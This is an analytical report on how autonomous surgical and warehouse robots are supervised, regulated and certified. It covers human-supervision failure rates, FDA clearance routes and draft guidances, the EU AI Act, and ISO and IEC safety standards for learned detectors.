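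In August, Agler had set out an FDA view of the benefits and risks of autonomy. Autonomous devices may work more consistently than people, make fewer errors under stress, bring specialist care to remote places and reduce clinicians' fatigue. But they may also fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and clinicians may defer to a machine that is wrong, reject one that is right or lose track of the patient's condition. Some of these benefits and risks are hard to separate, because a surgeon with less to do will tire less but may also follow the operation less closely.

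### The argument from supervision

Level 2 and 3 robots control risk by having the surgeon review and decide what the robot will do, as Lee and colleagues observe. They think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. The underlying argument is that a machine's error will not reach the patient because a clinician will notice it, will do so in time, will be able to correct it and will actually correct it. If any of these fails, so does the protection. The share of errors that supervision stops is

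s = P(notices) × P(in time) × P(able to correct) × P(corrects),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose each is 95 per cent. Then s is 81 per cent, and almost one error in five gets through. If the gallbladder robot chose the wrong duct once in 1,000 operations, a supervised robot would cut it about once in 5,400. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much less than "a surgeon is always in control" suggests.

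### Will the surgeon notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of it, a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

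| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the first column above what readers would have achieved unaided, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. The AI was also simulated, and its error rate of 30 per cent on the later images would be intolerable in a surgical robot. Rarer errors could well be harder to catch, because a surgeon who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has little reason to expect a wrong one.

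There is less evidence from surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from positive to negative and 2.59 per cent from negative to positive. If the expert answers were right, the surgeons' first ratings were too generous about three times as often as they were too harsh. The surgeons were reading text rather than operating. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) argues that time pressure and the apparent precision of numbers on a screen make automation bias worse in surgery.

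These results apply most directly when the gallbladder robot highlights a duct and prompts the surgeon to confirm it. They apply less to whether a surgeon would notice a visible error, such as an instrument suddenly jerking sideways.

### Will the surgeon notice in time?

Suppose the robot's scissors move towards the common bile duct at 5 millimetres per second, and the surgeon needs 0.8 seconds to react and press the stop button. In that time the scissors travel

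5 mm/s × 0.8 s = 4 mm.

The surgeon stops the scissors in time if the duct is 10 millimetres away, but not if it is 3 millimetres away, because the scissors then reach it after 0.6 seconds. Any delay in the robot's braking lets the scissors travel further. Slowing them to 2 millimetres per second cuts the travel to 1.6 millimetres, so a speed limit near vital structures can protect them better than a more alert surgeon can.

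A reaction time of 0.8 seconds also assumes that the surgeon is watching the scissors and knows at once that something is wrong. When the robot has mistaken one duct for another, it moves smoothly towards the wrong target, so the surgeon may take far longer to recognise the mistake than to press a button.

Most measurements of how long people need to take over from automation come from driving studies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer when they had been reading. People react faster in emergencies, and a surgeon at a console is probably more attentive than someone reading in a car. But even in 1.9 seconds, the scissors would travel 9.5 millimetres.

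The manufacturer can avoid the race by making the robot stop with its clip applier open around the duct and wait for approval, so that the surgeon has as long as necessary to look. Supervision suits bone milling largely for this reason, since the surgeon checks the plan before cutting starts and bone keeps its shape. Soft tissue moves and deforms, so the gallbladder robot may need approval at several points, and each extra request makes the surgeon more likely to approve without looking properly.

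### Can the surgeon correct it, and will they?

In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues distinguish surgical software from diagnostic software by whether its errors can be corrected. A doctor can often catch a wrong diagnosis before acting on it, but surgical guidance leads straight to irreversible acts. Their example is software that directs a surgeon to cut the bile duct. They class Maestro as moderate risk, and any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself as high risk.

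Where correction is possible, the surgeon still needs the skill to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, while depriving them of practice. A level 4 robot would do this, since it would hand over when its uncertainty became too great. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the likely result, in which people get control back with weakened skills and without a clear idea of what the machine was doing. Remote teleoperation also requires someone at the bedside who can open the abdomen by hand if the connection fails, because a surgeon in another city cannot.

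A clinician may also see a conflict and trust the machine anyway. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10 per cent. Neither this study nor the mammogram experiment, as reported, shows how many people missed the error and how many noticed it but deferred. Designers need to know because a clearer picture helps only those who missed the error, while those who deferred need permission to overrule the machine and an easy way to do it.

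Supervisors also make errors of their own. If p is the probability that the robot is wrong and f is the probability that a surgeon harms the patient by overriding a correct action, supervision is worthwhile only when

s × p > f.

With the earlier figures, s × p is 0.81 in 1,000 operations. If surgeons did harm through mistaken overrides once in 1,000 operations, patients would be slightly safer without supervision. As robots improve, p falls, so supervision must do less harm to be worthwhile. Determining whether supervision makes a particular robot safer requires measuring all three quantities, and manufacturers have far more data on p than on the other two.

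*The robotic PIANO* recommends that every automated function come with a statement of its operating domain, uncertainty, ways of failing, handover plan, override rights and responsible supervisor. Such a statement would at least give an assessor something to test. For the gallbladder robot, researchers could simulate operations in which it occasionally picks the wrong duct, and record how many surgeons stop it and how far it is from the duct when they do.

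### One operator and fifty robots

Warehouse companies may have one remote operator watch a whole fleet. Suppose an operator watches 50 robots, looking at each for two seconds in turn. Each robot then goes unwatched for 98 seconds at a time. Travelling at 2 metres per second, it would reach a worker 1.8 metres ahead in less than a second. The operator will almost never notice such a hazard in time, so the robot has to stop by itself, and a safety case should give the operator no credit for preventing collisions.

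The operator can still help robots that have stopped, for example in front of a fallen box. If each robot asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, the operator handles 25 requests an hour and is busy 42 per cent of the time. When requests arrive at random, about four in ten have to wait. If a spill blocks the main aisle and ten robots ask at once, the last waits nine minutes. An operator in a hurry may then tell a robot stopped at a fallen box to proceed without first checking behind the box.

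Hospitals may face the same trade-off. Agler suggests that self-adjusting ventilators could let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic, but a patient whose ventilator needs attention may not survive a nine-minute wait.

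## How surgical devices with learned components reach the market

To sell the gallbladder robot in the United States, its manufacturer has to convince the FDA that the robot is safe enough. How much evidence the manufacturer needs depends largely on whether the FDA agrees that a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes and their evidence

The 510(k) route is named after a section of the US law on medical devices. The manufacturer compares its device with one that is already legally on the market, called the predicate. The evidence usually consists of bench tests, electrical safety tests, software documents and usability studies. The FDA can also ask for clinical data, though most of the robots surveyed by Lee and colleagues were submitted without any. Intuitive took the da Vinci through this route in 2000.

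For De Novo classification, the manufacturer must show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks and that rules can control those risks. The FDA writes these rules, called special controls, and every later device of the same type must meet them. A competitor can then file a 510(k) with the first device as its predicate.

Class III devices go through premarket approval, which normally requires a clinical trial and does not rely on comparison with a device already on the market. The FDA usually inspects the factory as well, and the manufacturer needs further permission for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

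| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | Bench, software and usability tests; sometimes clinical data |
| De Novo | The benefits outweigh the risks, and special controls can manage those risks | The same tests, often with a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective in its own right | Clinical trials, full technical data and a factory inspection |

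The gallbladder robot's manufacturer would probably prefer a 510(k), with a surgeon-steered robot already cleared for gallbladder removal as the predicate. The FDA could object that it never had to assess whether the older robot could tell one duct from another, because the surgeon did that. The manufacturer would then need one of the other two routes.

### What outsiders can learn about a cleared device

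The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises, and the evidence can be informative. Caption Guidance, the heart-ultrasound software mentioned earlier, tells the user how to move the probe to get a usable picture. It had no predicate, so it went through De Novo classification. The FDA described two studies when it authorised the software. In one, trained sonographers scanned patients with and without the software and obtained pictures of similar quality. In the other, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software, and five cardiologists judged their pictures.

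Narang and colleagues published the nurses' results in 2021. The nurses scanned 240 patients at two academic hospitals. Their pictures were good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8 per cent of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 per cent. These figures are useful because they measure what a nurse and the software achieve together. They do not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis, or how well nurses would do in a small clinic without a research team nearby.

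Moon Surgical took Maestro, which moves its own camera, through the 510(k) route (K242323). A 510(k) summary must identify the predicate device, describe the new device, compare the two devices' technology and briefly discuss any tests that the comparison relies on. A surgeon would also want to know how often Maestro's tracker follows the wrong object, how far the camera moves before someone stops it and whether smoke or blood makes errors more common, but the rules do not require the manufacturer to publish this information.

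### The argument from equivalence

Every 510(k) clearance rests on three stated premises: the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, any differences in technology raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Concluding that the new device is acceptably safe requires a fourth, unstated premise, that the predicate was acceptably safe.

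The first premise is easier to satisfy than it sounds because manufacturers can describe an intended use broadly. For example, "for positioning an endoscope" can describe both an arm that holds a camera still and one that aims it autonomously. Manufacturers can also add procedures to a device through a 510(k). The FDA cautioned against robotic surgery in mastectomy in 2019 and 2021, removed those warnings in 2024, and cleared the da Vinci SP for nipple-sparing mastectomy in December 2025.

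Learned components cause more trouble for the second premise than for the first. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it, provided that the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Whether it does depends on how someone words the question. "Does the camera show the surgeon the right place?" applies to both a hand-held camera and Maestro, while "Does the tracker recognise an instrument covered in blood?" applies only to Maestro. Manufacturers have an incentive to prefer the first wording because it supports a claim of equivalence.

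In 2023, Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices descended from one without AI. A long line of predicates may therefore provide little experience with learned components. The FDA was not necessarily wrong to clear these devices, since an AI feature may do something minor.

The third premise can hold on average and still mislead. Suppose an old and a new instrument tracker each make an error in 2 per cent of operations. The old one fails when smoke fills the picture, which surgeons can see for themselves, so they catch 90 per cent of its errors. The new one handles smoke well but sometimes mistakes a shiny clip for an instrument in a clear picture, and surgeons catch only half of those errors. The share of operations with an uncaught error is

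old: 2% × 10% = 0.2%; new: 2% × 50% = 1%.

The trackers have the same score, but the new one causes five times as many uncaught errors. Conventional software can have this problem too, but its developers can usually identify the part they changed and test it. Retraining a learned component can change its behaviour on any picture, including ones the previous version handled correctly.

Small losses can also build up over several generations. No study of finite size can prove that two devices are exactly equal, so statisticians set a margin and test whether the new device is worse by more than that. If the first device has an error rate p₀ and each successor may be worse than its predecessor by up to a margin m, then after n generations the rate can reach

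pₙ = p₀ + n × m.

With a starting rate of 1 per cent and a margin of half a percentage point, the fourth successor could have an error rate of 3 per cent even though each device counted as "equivalent" to its predicate. Developers revise learned components often, so the number of successors can grow quickly. They could prevent this drift by comparing each version with the original device or a fixed target, as well as with the latest predicate.

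### Should equivalence be enough?

The best-known criticism came in 2011 from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The committee, commissioned by the FDA, concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a true evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as its standard was substantial equivalence, and recommended replacing the process. Many predicates went back to devices sold before 1976, when the modern law came in, and nobody had systematically assessed those devices. The criticism concerns the fourth premise, so it applies to a stapler as much as to a duct detector.

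The FDA disagreed that the 510(k) process should be abolished, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it. Most new devices differ only slightly from older ones, and requiring a full trial for each small improvement would be slow and expensive. A predicate that has been used for years also has a track record that a trial of a few hundred patients cannot match. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The FDA can also demand clinical data or refuse to find a new device equivalent.

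The track record is good evidence for the arms, motors and surgeon's controls that a new robot may share with the old one, but weak evidence for a learned duct detector, because none of those 3.1 million procedures tested it. A reviewer could therefore reasonably accept equivalence for the shared parts and ask for direct evidence on the detector. The law allows this, but the reviewer has to notice the problem and know what data to ask for.

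The FDA may have too few people who can do that. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the agency had lost about 15 of the roughly 40 AI scientists in the division that helps reviewers assess such devices. Another group, which develops digital health policy, had lost about a third of its staff. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of AI devices. The health department said it wanted to expand its capacity in this area. The staff losses weaken the argument that the FDA will catch the cases in which equivalence is a poor guide, though they do not show that any particular clearance was wrong.

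### The September 2026 draft on surgical robots

Surgical robots have been in US operating rooms since 1992, but the FDA's draft guidance appears to be the first formal guidance on them from the agency's device centre, as Medmarc noted. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the draft under 24 September.

The FDA makes recommendations on clinical and non-clinical testing. The draft also covers wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and labelling, Kelly reported. Delay is among the easier properties to test. Engineers can attach one motion sensor to the surgeon's hand control and another to the instrument tip, then move the control and measure the time between the two signals. If the delay is 0.2 seconds and the hand moves at 100 millimetres per second, the instrument trails the hand by 20 millimetres, more than the width of the common bile duct. To test position control,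 engineers can command a movement of 10 millimetres and measure how far the tip travels, with and without a load.

Tests of delay and position work because everyone agrees on the right result. For example, a robot commanded to move 10 millimetres should move 10 millimetres. A duct detector has only surgeons' labels as a reference, so good results for delay and position show how accurately the robot will reach the duct it has chosen, but not whether it chose the right one. Animal tests can help a little because living tissue bleeds and moves with each breath, but a healthy pig does not have the scarred and inflamed anatomy in which surgeons confuse the ducts.

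The FDA's draft guidance covers devices that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may also be relevant to them. According to Medmarc, the draft also excludes robots that place catheters and similar devices. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes the draft more broadly, as covering robots of all types, including those for heart procedures.

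It is unclear whether the draft applies to the gallbladder robot. A surgeon supervises the robot, which suggests that the draft applies, but the robot clips and cuts by itself, which suggests that it doesn't. The same question arises to a lesser degree for Maestro when its camera follows an instrument. Until the FDA defines more precisely what the draft covers, manufacturers of such machines will have to ask the agency about each case.

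Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, bring its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. AdvaMed, the main US trade association for device manufacturers, urged the agency on 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, Targeted News Service reported. A manufacturer with an unusual robot needs room to design its own tests, but if every manufacturer chooses its own, reviewers will find it harder to compare robots and to spot tests chosen because they were easy to pass.

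Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finishing the guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027.

### The January 2025 draft on AI in devices

The FDA's recommendations for learned components are mostly in its separate January 2025 draft. The agency distinguishes between the device, which is the whole product; an AI-enabled function, which is one purpose of the product that uses AI; and a model, which is the mathematical construct that turns new data into a prediction. In the gallbladder robot, the robot is the device, finding the duct is the function and the trained network is the model. Even if the model scores excellently, the function and the device still need to be assessed.

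The FDA wants a manufacturer to describe how people will use the device, assess its risks and explain where the training and test data came from. It also asks for the model's development history, the validation results and plans for cybersecurity and for monitoring performance after sale. It repeatedly asks whether the device works similarly well for patients of different race, ethnicity, sex and age. The manufacturer of a duct detector should also check performance in groups that matter to this operation, such as patients with severe inflammation, because a good overall score can hide poor results in a small group.

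The draft would also give outsiders more information. It includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, a short standard description of the model, its data, its performance and its limits. If manufacturers adopted this format, surgeons could compare the trackers in two camera robots before buying either. However, manufacturers may follow a different approach if it satisfies the law.

Trade groups have mainly objected to the draft guidance's breadth. RAPS reported that AdvaMed and MDMA asked the FDA in 2025 to concentrate on more complex AI, and that AdvaMed named deep learning in particular. AdvaMed later told the agency that final guidance would bring clarity but repeated that the draft was "one-size-fits-all" (RAPS, 2025). Narrowing the scope to deep learning would make little difference to surgical robots, since developers nearly always build instrument trackers and duct detectors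 with deep neural networks.

Almost two years later, the document is still a draft. MedTech Dive reported that for the 2026 fiscal year the FDA had put it on a second list of guidance to finish if resources allowed. Taylor writes that the agency has now moved it to the top list for 2027 and also plans draft advice on generative AI. In a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, the FDA has suggested that it could ask for more evidence as a device becomes more autonomous and its output matters more to the patient. The law firm Katten stresses that this paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

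### Machines that already act by themselves

The FDA has more experience with autonomy than its surgical robot guidance suggests. The autonomous medical devices listed as examples in FDA slides include insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves and implants that correct an abnormal heart rhythm. The insulin pumps are physiologic closed-loop devices, in which a sensor measures something in the patient's body, an algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and the device delivers or removes a drug, fluid or energy to bring the measurement closer to the target. Other examples are anaesthesia machines that adjust the drug to the patient's brain activity and ventilators that adjust oxygen to the level in the blood.

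FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is the nearest thing to a finished guide for a surgical robot that acts alone. The agency asks manufacturers to examine hazards that come from the patient, the device and the user, and it names algorithm flaws, poor transparency and automation bias among the dangers that automation can introduce. It then describes several ways to test the device before anyone connects it to a patient:

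- Engineers can analyse the control algorithm mathematically, for example to see whether it settles at the target or swings back and forth.
- They can run the whole system as a simulation, with thousands of virtual patients who respond differently to the drug.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the real controller to a simulated patient, which can reveal delays and faults that a pure simulation leaves out.
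- They can test the device on animals.

The gallbladder robot doesn't fit the FDA's definition because it does not hold a bodily variable at a target. Its developers could still borrow the methods, for instance by feeding simulated camera images to the real robot. However, simulating how an inflamed gallbladder looks and tears is much harder than simulating a diabetic patient, which scientists can do fairly well after decades of studying how blood sugar responds to insulin. Errors are also harder to correct. If an insulin pump delivers slightly too much, the next reading shows blood sugar falling and the pump reduces the dose, but further readings would not let the robot undo a cut to the wrong duct.

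The FDA also excludes machine learning from the specific recommendations in this guidance, and advises manufacturers who use machine learning in a control algorithm to discuss their design and test plans with the agency in advance. A manufacturer whose robot uses machine learning and acts autonomously therefore has a draft guidance on machine learning and a separate guidance on autonomy that was written for different machines.

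### Two standards reviewers will expect

Manufacturers also use international standards to show that they have followed good practice. IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. A manufacturer first assigns its software to class A, B or C according to the harm a failure could cause, with class C for possible death or serious injury. For this classification, it must assume that the software will fail, because nobody has a dependable way to calculate the probability of failure. It then has to specify, design, test and maintain the software, with more detailed work for the higher classes.

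The gallbladder robot's duct detector would start in class C. But the standard allows manufacturers to count protections outside the software, which can include clinical procedures, so a manufacturer might argue that the surgeon's confirmation justifies a lower class. That argument would depend on evidence that surgeons notice wrong suggestions. The standard also includes little about training data, although a neural network can pick the wrong duct even when the few hundred lines of code that run it have no errors.

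IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. It covers risks such as unintended movement and the mechanical and electrical hazards of the arms and instruments, but it doesn't specify how accurately software must recognise anatomy.

### The European route

In the European Union, surgical robots are certified by notified bodies rather than by a central agency like the FDA. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer hires a notified body, often a private company, which a national authority supervises. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documents and the clinical evaluation, which must cover all available evidence on the device's benefits and risks. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years, which allows the manufacturer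 to put the CE mark on the robot and sell it across the EU. The notified body continues to audit the manufacturer regularly while the certificate is valid.

The depth of the examination depends on the device's class, which runs from I through IIa and IIb to III. A surgeon-controlled robot that cuts or burns tissue typically belongs in IIb. Under the regulation, treatment devices belong in class III if they contain a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, as closed-loop systems do. The gallbladder robot's manufacturer and its notified body would have to decide whether finding the duct counts as such a function.

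European manufacturers can also rely on equivalence, but the conditions are stricter than in the US. They must show that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar, and the regulation lists software algorithms among the technical characteristics. For a class III device, a manufacturer that relies on a competitor's product needs a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's technical documents. In the US, a company can use a competitor's robot as a predicate without seeing those documents. A European manufacturer would struggle to show that a robot with a learned duct detector is equivalent to one without, so it would probably need its own clinical data.

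### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, which covers AI across many products, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The learned parts of the gallbladder robot would meet both conditions, so its manufacturer would need to manage the quality of the training data, keep automatic logs, design the robot for human oversight and demonstrate suitable accuracy and robustness. The notified body would check these requirements as part of its medical device assessment.

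Amendments agreed in 2026 gave manufacturers until 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to comply with these rules for AI in regulated products. The new deadline for the separate list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, is 2 December 2027.

The same amendments exempt machinery from the direct application of the high-risk rules and leave the EU to set requirements for AI in machines under its Machinery Regulation. The exemption depends on the law under which a product is assessed. Surgical robots are assessed under the Medical Device Regulation, so the exemption does not cover them, even though that regulation requires manufacturers to meet machinery safety requirements where those are more specific. A warehouse robot with an equally fallible detector can benefit from the exemption. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change for medical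 devices as part of a separate revision of their rules. The change would narrow that difference if it became law.

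## How protective functions on mobile robots are certified

To make a warehouse robot stop for people, most manufacturers rely on hardware that contains no learned component.

### The scanner, the field and the brakes

A safety laser scanner sits low on the front of the robot and sweeps pulses of infrared light across a horizontal plane. It measures distance by timing each echo. An echo that returns after about 17 nanoseconds comes from an object 2.5 metres away, because light travels the 5 metres there and back in that time. Engineers define a protective field in the scanner's settings. The scanner cannot tell a worker from a cardboard box, but it does not need to, because anything inside the field that reflects enough light triggers a stop.

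While the field is clear, the scanner keeps two output signals on. Both turn off when something enters the field or when the scanner's self-tests find a fault, and a safety controller then cuts the drive power. Springs apply the brakes whenever power is lost, so even a broken cable stops the robot. Intertek (2026), a testing company, says the whole machine should likewise respond to a localisation, sensor or software fault by entering a safe state, which usually means stopping and staying stopped until it is safe to resume.

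The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance, d = vt + v²/(2a). The earlier example assumed strong brakes. A robot with a tall load may have to brake at only 1.0 metre per second squared to keep the load from tipping. At 2.0 metres per second, with 0.3 seconds between detection and braking, it needs

d = 2.0 × 0.3 + 2.0²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres.

Engineers then add a margin for measurement error and worn brakes. At 1.0 metre per second, the robot needs a field of only 0.8 metres. If it kept the longer full-speed field at that speed, it would stop for every rack it turned towards, so manufacturers store several fields and the robot switches between them as its speed changes. A robot that used the 0.8-metre field at full speed would stop 1.8 metres too late, so the speed measurement is part of the safety function.

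The formula also assumes that the person stands still. This robot takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.7 metres. A worker who walks towards the robot while reading a label can collide with it even if the scanner, controller and brakes work correctly.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

The performance levels in ISO 13849 depend on the rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that prevent the safety function from stopping the robot when it should. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and the two scales overlap.

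| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in a million up to 3 in a million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million up to 1 in a million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

Engineers determine the level a function needs by asking whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed and whether they could usually get out of the way. A heavy robot in a busy aisle can injure people seriously and often comes near them, but they can usually avoid it, so its protective function needs level d.

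Designers add up the dangerous failure rates of the design's parts to find the level it achieves. Suppose the scanner has 8 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, the safety controller 1, and the power cut-off and brakes 5. The total is 14 per 100 million hours, which is within the band for level d. Under the standard, the level also depends on the layout. A level d function usually has two channels, so that one can still stop the robot if the other fails. It usually also has tests that detect a failed channel before the second one fails.

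These rates are low for a single robot, but the failures add up across a fleet. Fifty robots running day and night accumulate 438,000 hours a year. At the worse end of level d, the fleet would have a dangerous failure about every two years, and at the better end about every 23 years.

The calculation covers random hardware failures. It cannot cover design mistakes, such as a programming error that selects the wrong field, because such a mistake is present either in every robot or in none. Standards address these mistakes by prescribing written requirements, reviews and tests. O'Brien (2025), who works for exida, a company that certifies safety systems, writes in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* that the safety community analyses hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively.

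### What the mobile-robot standards require

ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks and fits the warehouse robot best. It requires level d for the function that detects people. Testers check this function with two cylinders, an upright one as thin as a shin and a thicker one lying on the floor like a fallen person. The standard also covers the site. For example, where the route leaves less than half a metre of clearance beside the truck, the operating company must treat the area as a hazard zone and take extra precautions.

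In the US, ANSI R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those that steer around obstacles instead of following a fixed path. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers. Part 2 (2023) is for the companies that install robots at a site. These companies must assess the risks of the complete installation, including racks and doors.

ISO 10218 mainly covers industrial robot arms, so it is relevant to mobile robots that carry one. The 2025 edition specifies the performance required of individual safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition, and includes most of the previously separate guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace.

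ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots such as mobile servants in the home, comes closest to addressing learned components. It lists wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm that wrong decisions can cause.

That still does not explain how a manufacturer can show that a neural network recognises people. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, written for the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues reviewed the machinery standards and found that they mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software, with little guidance on suitable models, measures or ways to reduce errors.

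### From "rarely breaks" to "rarely hits people"

A level d certificate supports the claim that the hardware of the stop function will rarely break. The buyer wants assurance that the robot will rarely hit people. To infer that from the certificate, the manufacturer has to assume that an unbroken sensor detects everyone who enters the field and that the field is large enough to protect them.

The assumption about detection is well supported for laser scanners. Detection depends on whether a leg in the field returns enough light, and testers can use a thin, dark cylinder as the worst case. Rain and fog make detection harder outdoors. IEC 62998, a standard for sensors that protect people, therefore pays special attention to the dependability of detection and to environmental influences, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery. Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons*. SICK's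 outdoorScan3 was the first outdoor safety laser scanner certified under the standard, according to TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*.

Most mobile robots scan a single horizontal plane and cannot detect people or objects above or below it, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. A worker leaning out from a ladder may therefore be in the path of the robot's load without crossing the scanned plane. Still, an engineer can find this gap by drawing the robot, its load and the plane on paper.

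Nobody can make a similar drawing for a learned detector. It can miss a crouching worker while its camera, processor and cables all work. If h is the hardware's rate of dangerous failure, n the number of encounters with people per hour and m the probability that an unbroken detector misses the person, then the robot fails to stop at a rate of roughly

h + n × m.

For the hardware above, h is 14 per 100 million hours. The detector in the earlier safety case could miss one person in 100,000. With two encounters an hour, n × m is then 2 per 100,000 hours, more than 140 times the hardware's contribution, so better hardware would make almost no difference. To keep misses alone below one per million hours, the upper limit of level d, the detector could miss at most one person in two million. A later section covers how much testing it takes to show this.

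A trained detector whose parameters are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time, so if it misses a worker in one picture, it will miss the worker in every copy. Certifying it is difficult because nobody can list in advance the pictures on which it fails. Some writers instead trace the difficulty to randomness. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) contrasts conventional systems, which give the same output for the same input, with learned ones, which may not.

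The probability m also changes from one building to the next. O'Brien calculates the failure rate for an operating domain by adding up the failure rates for different situations, each weighted by how often it occurs there:

λ(domain) = Σ λ(x) × p(x).

Suppose a detector misses one standing worker in a million and one crouching worker in 10,000. In a warehouse where workers are crouching in 2 per cent of encounters, it misses about 3 workers per million encounters. In a warehouse where they are crouching in half of encounters, it misses about 50. A manufacturer can print one hardware failure rate on a scanner's data sheet, but a single miss rate for a learned detector would be wrong at many of the sites that use it.

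### Functional insufficiency

"Functional insufficiency" is the car industry's term for a dangerous limitation in a system where nothing has broken. ISO 21448 deals with these limitations in road vehicles. Simkin (2021) summarises the standard's aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or insufficient performance. A requirement to detect "pedestrians" that nobody extended to people in wheelchairs is an insufficient specification. If the specification does include wheelchairs but the detector often misses them, the performance is insufficient.

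In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. Low sun or an unusual coat could be one. Engineers look for triggering conditions through analysis and testing, then change the design, restrict where the vehicle operates or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend keeping a library of these conditions that later projects can use.

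This gives engineers a way to search for problems but no criterion for when to stop. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where experts from industry and universities complained that ISO 21448 is notoriously ambiguous about machine learning and does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. More fundamentally, they said, engineers know how conventional hardware and software fail and use that knowledge to decide what to test, but they have no comparable theory for learned models.

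O'Brien lists software checks that do not carry over directly to a neural network. An assessor of conventional software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, check that tests have run every line, and test small units separately. In a network, no particular group of numbers corresponds to "detect crouching workers", so none of these checks works as intended. The assessor can still test the whole network from outside, which again raises the question of how many test pictures are enough.

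### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the main international document on AI in safety functions outside the car industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it word for word as an Indian standard. The text states that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI by how a machine uses it and how well engineers can assure the technology.

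The answer to the first question is a usage level. The warehouse examples here are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic reports a dirty lens |
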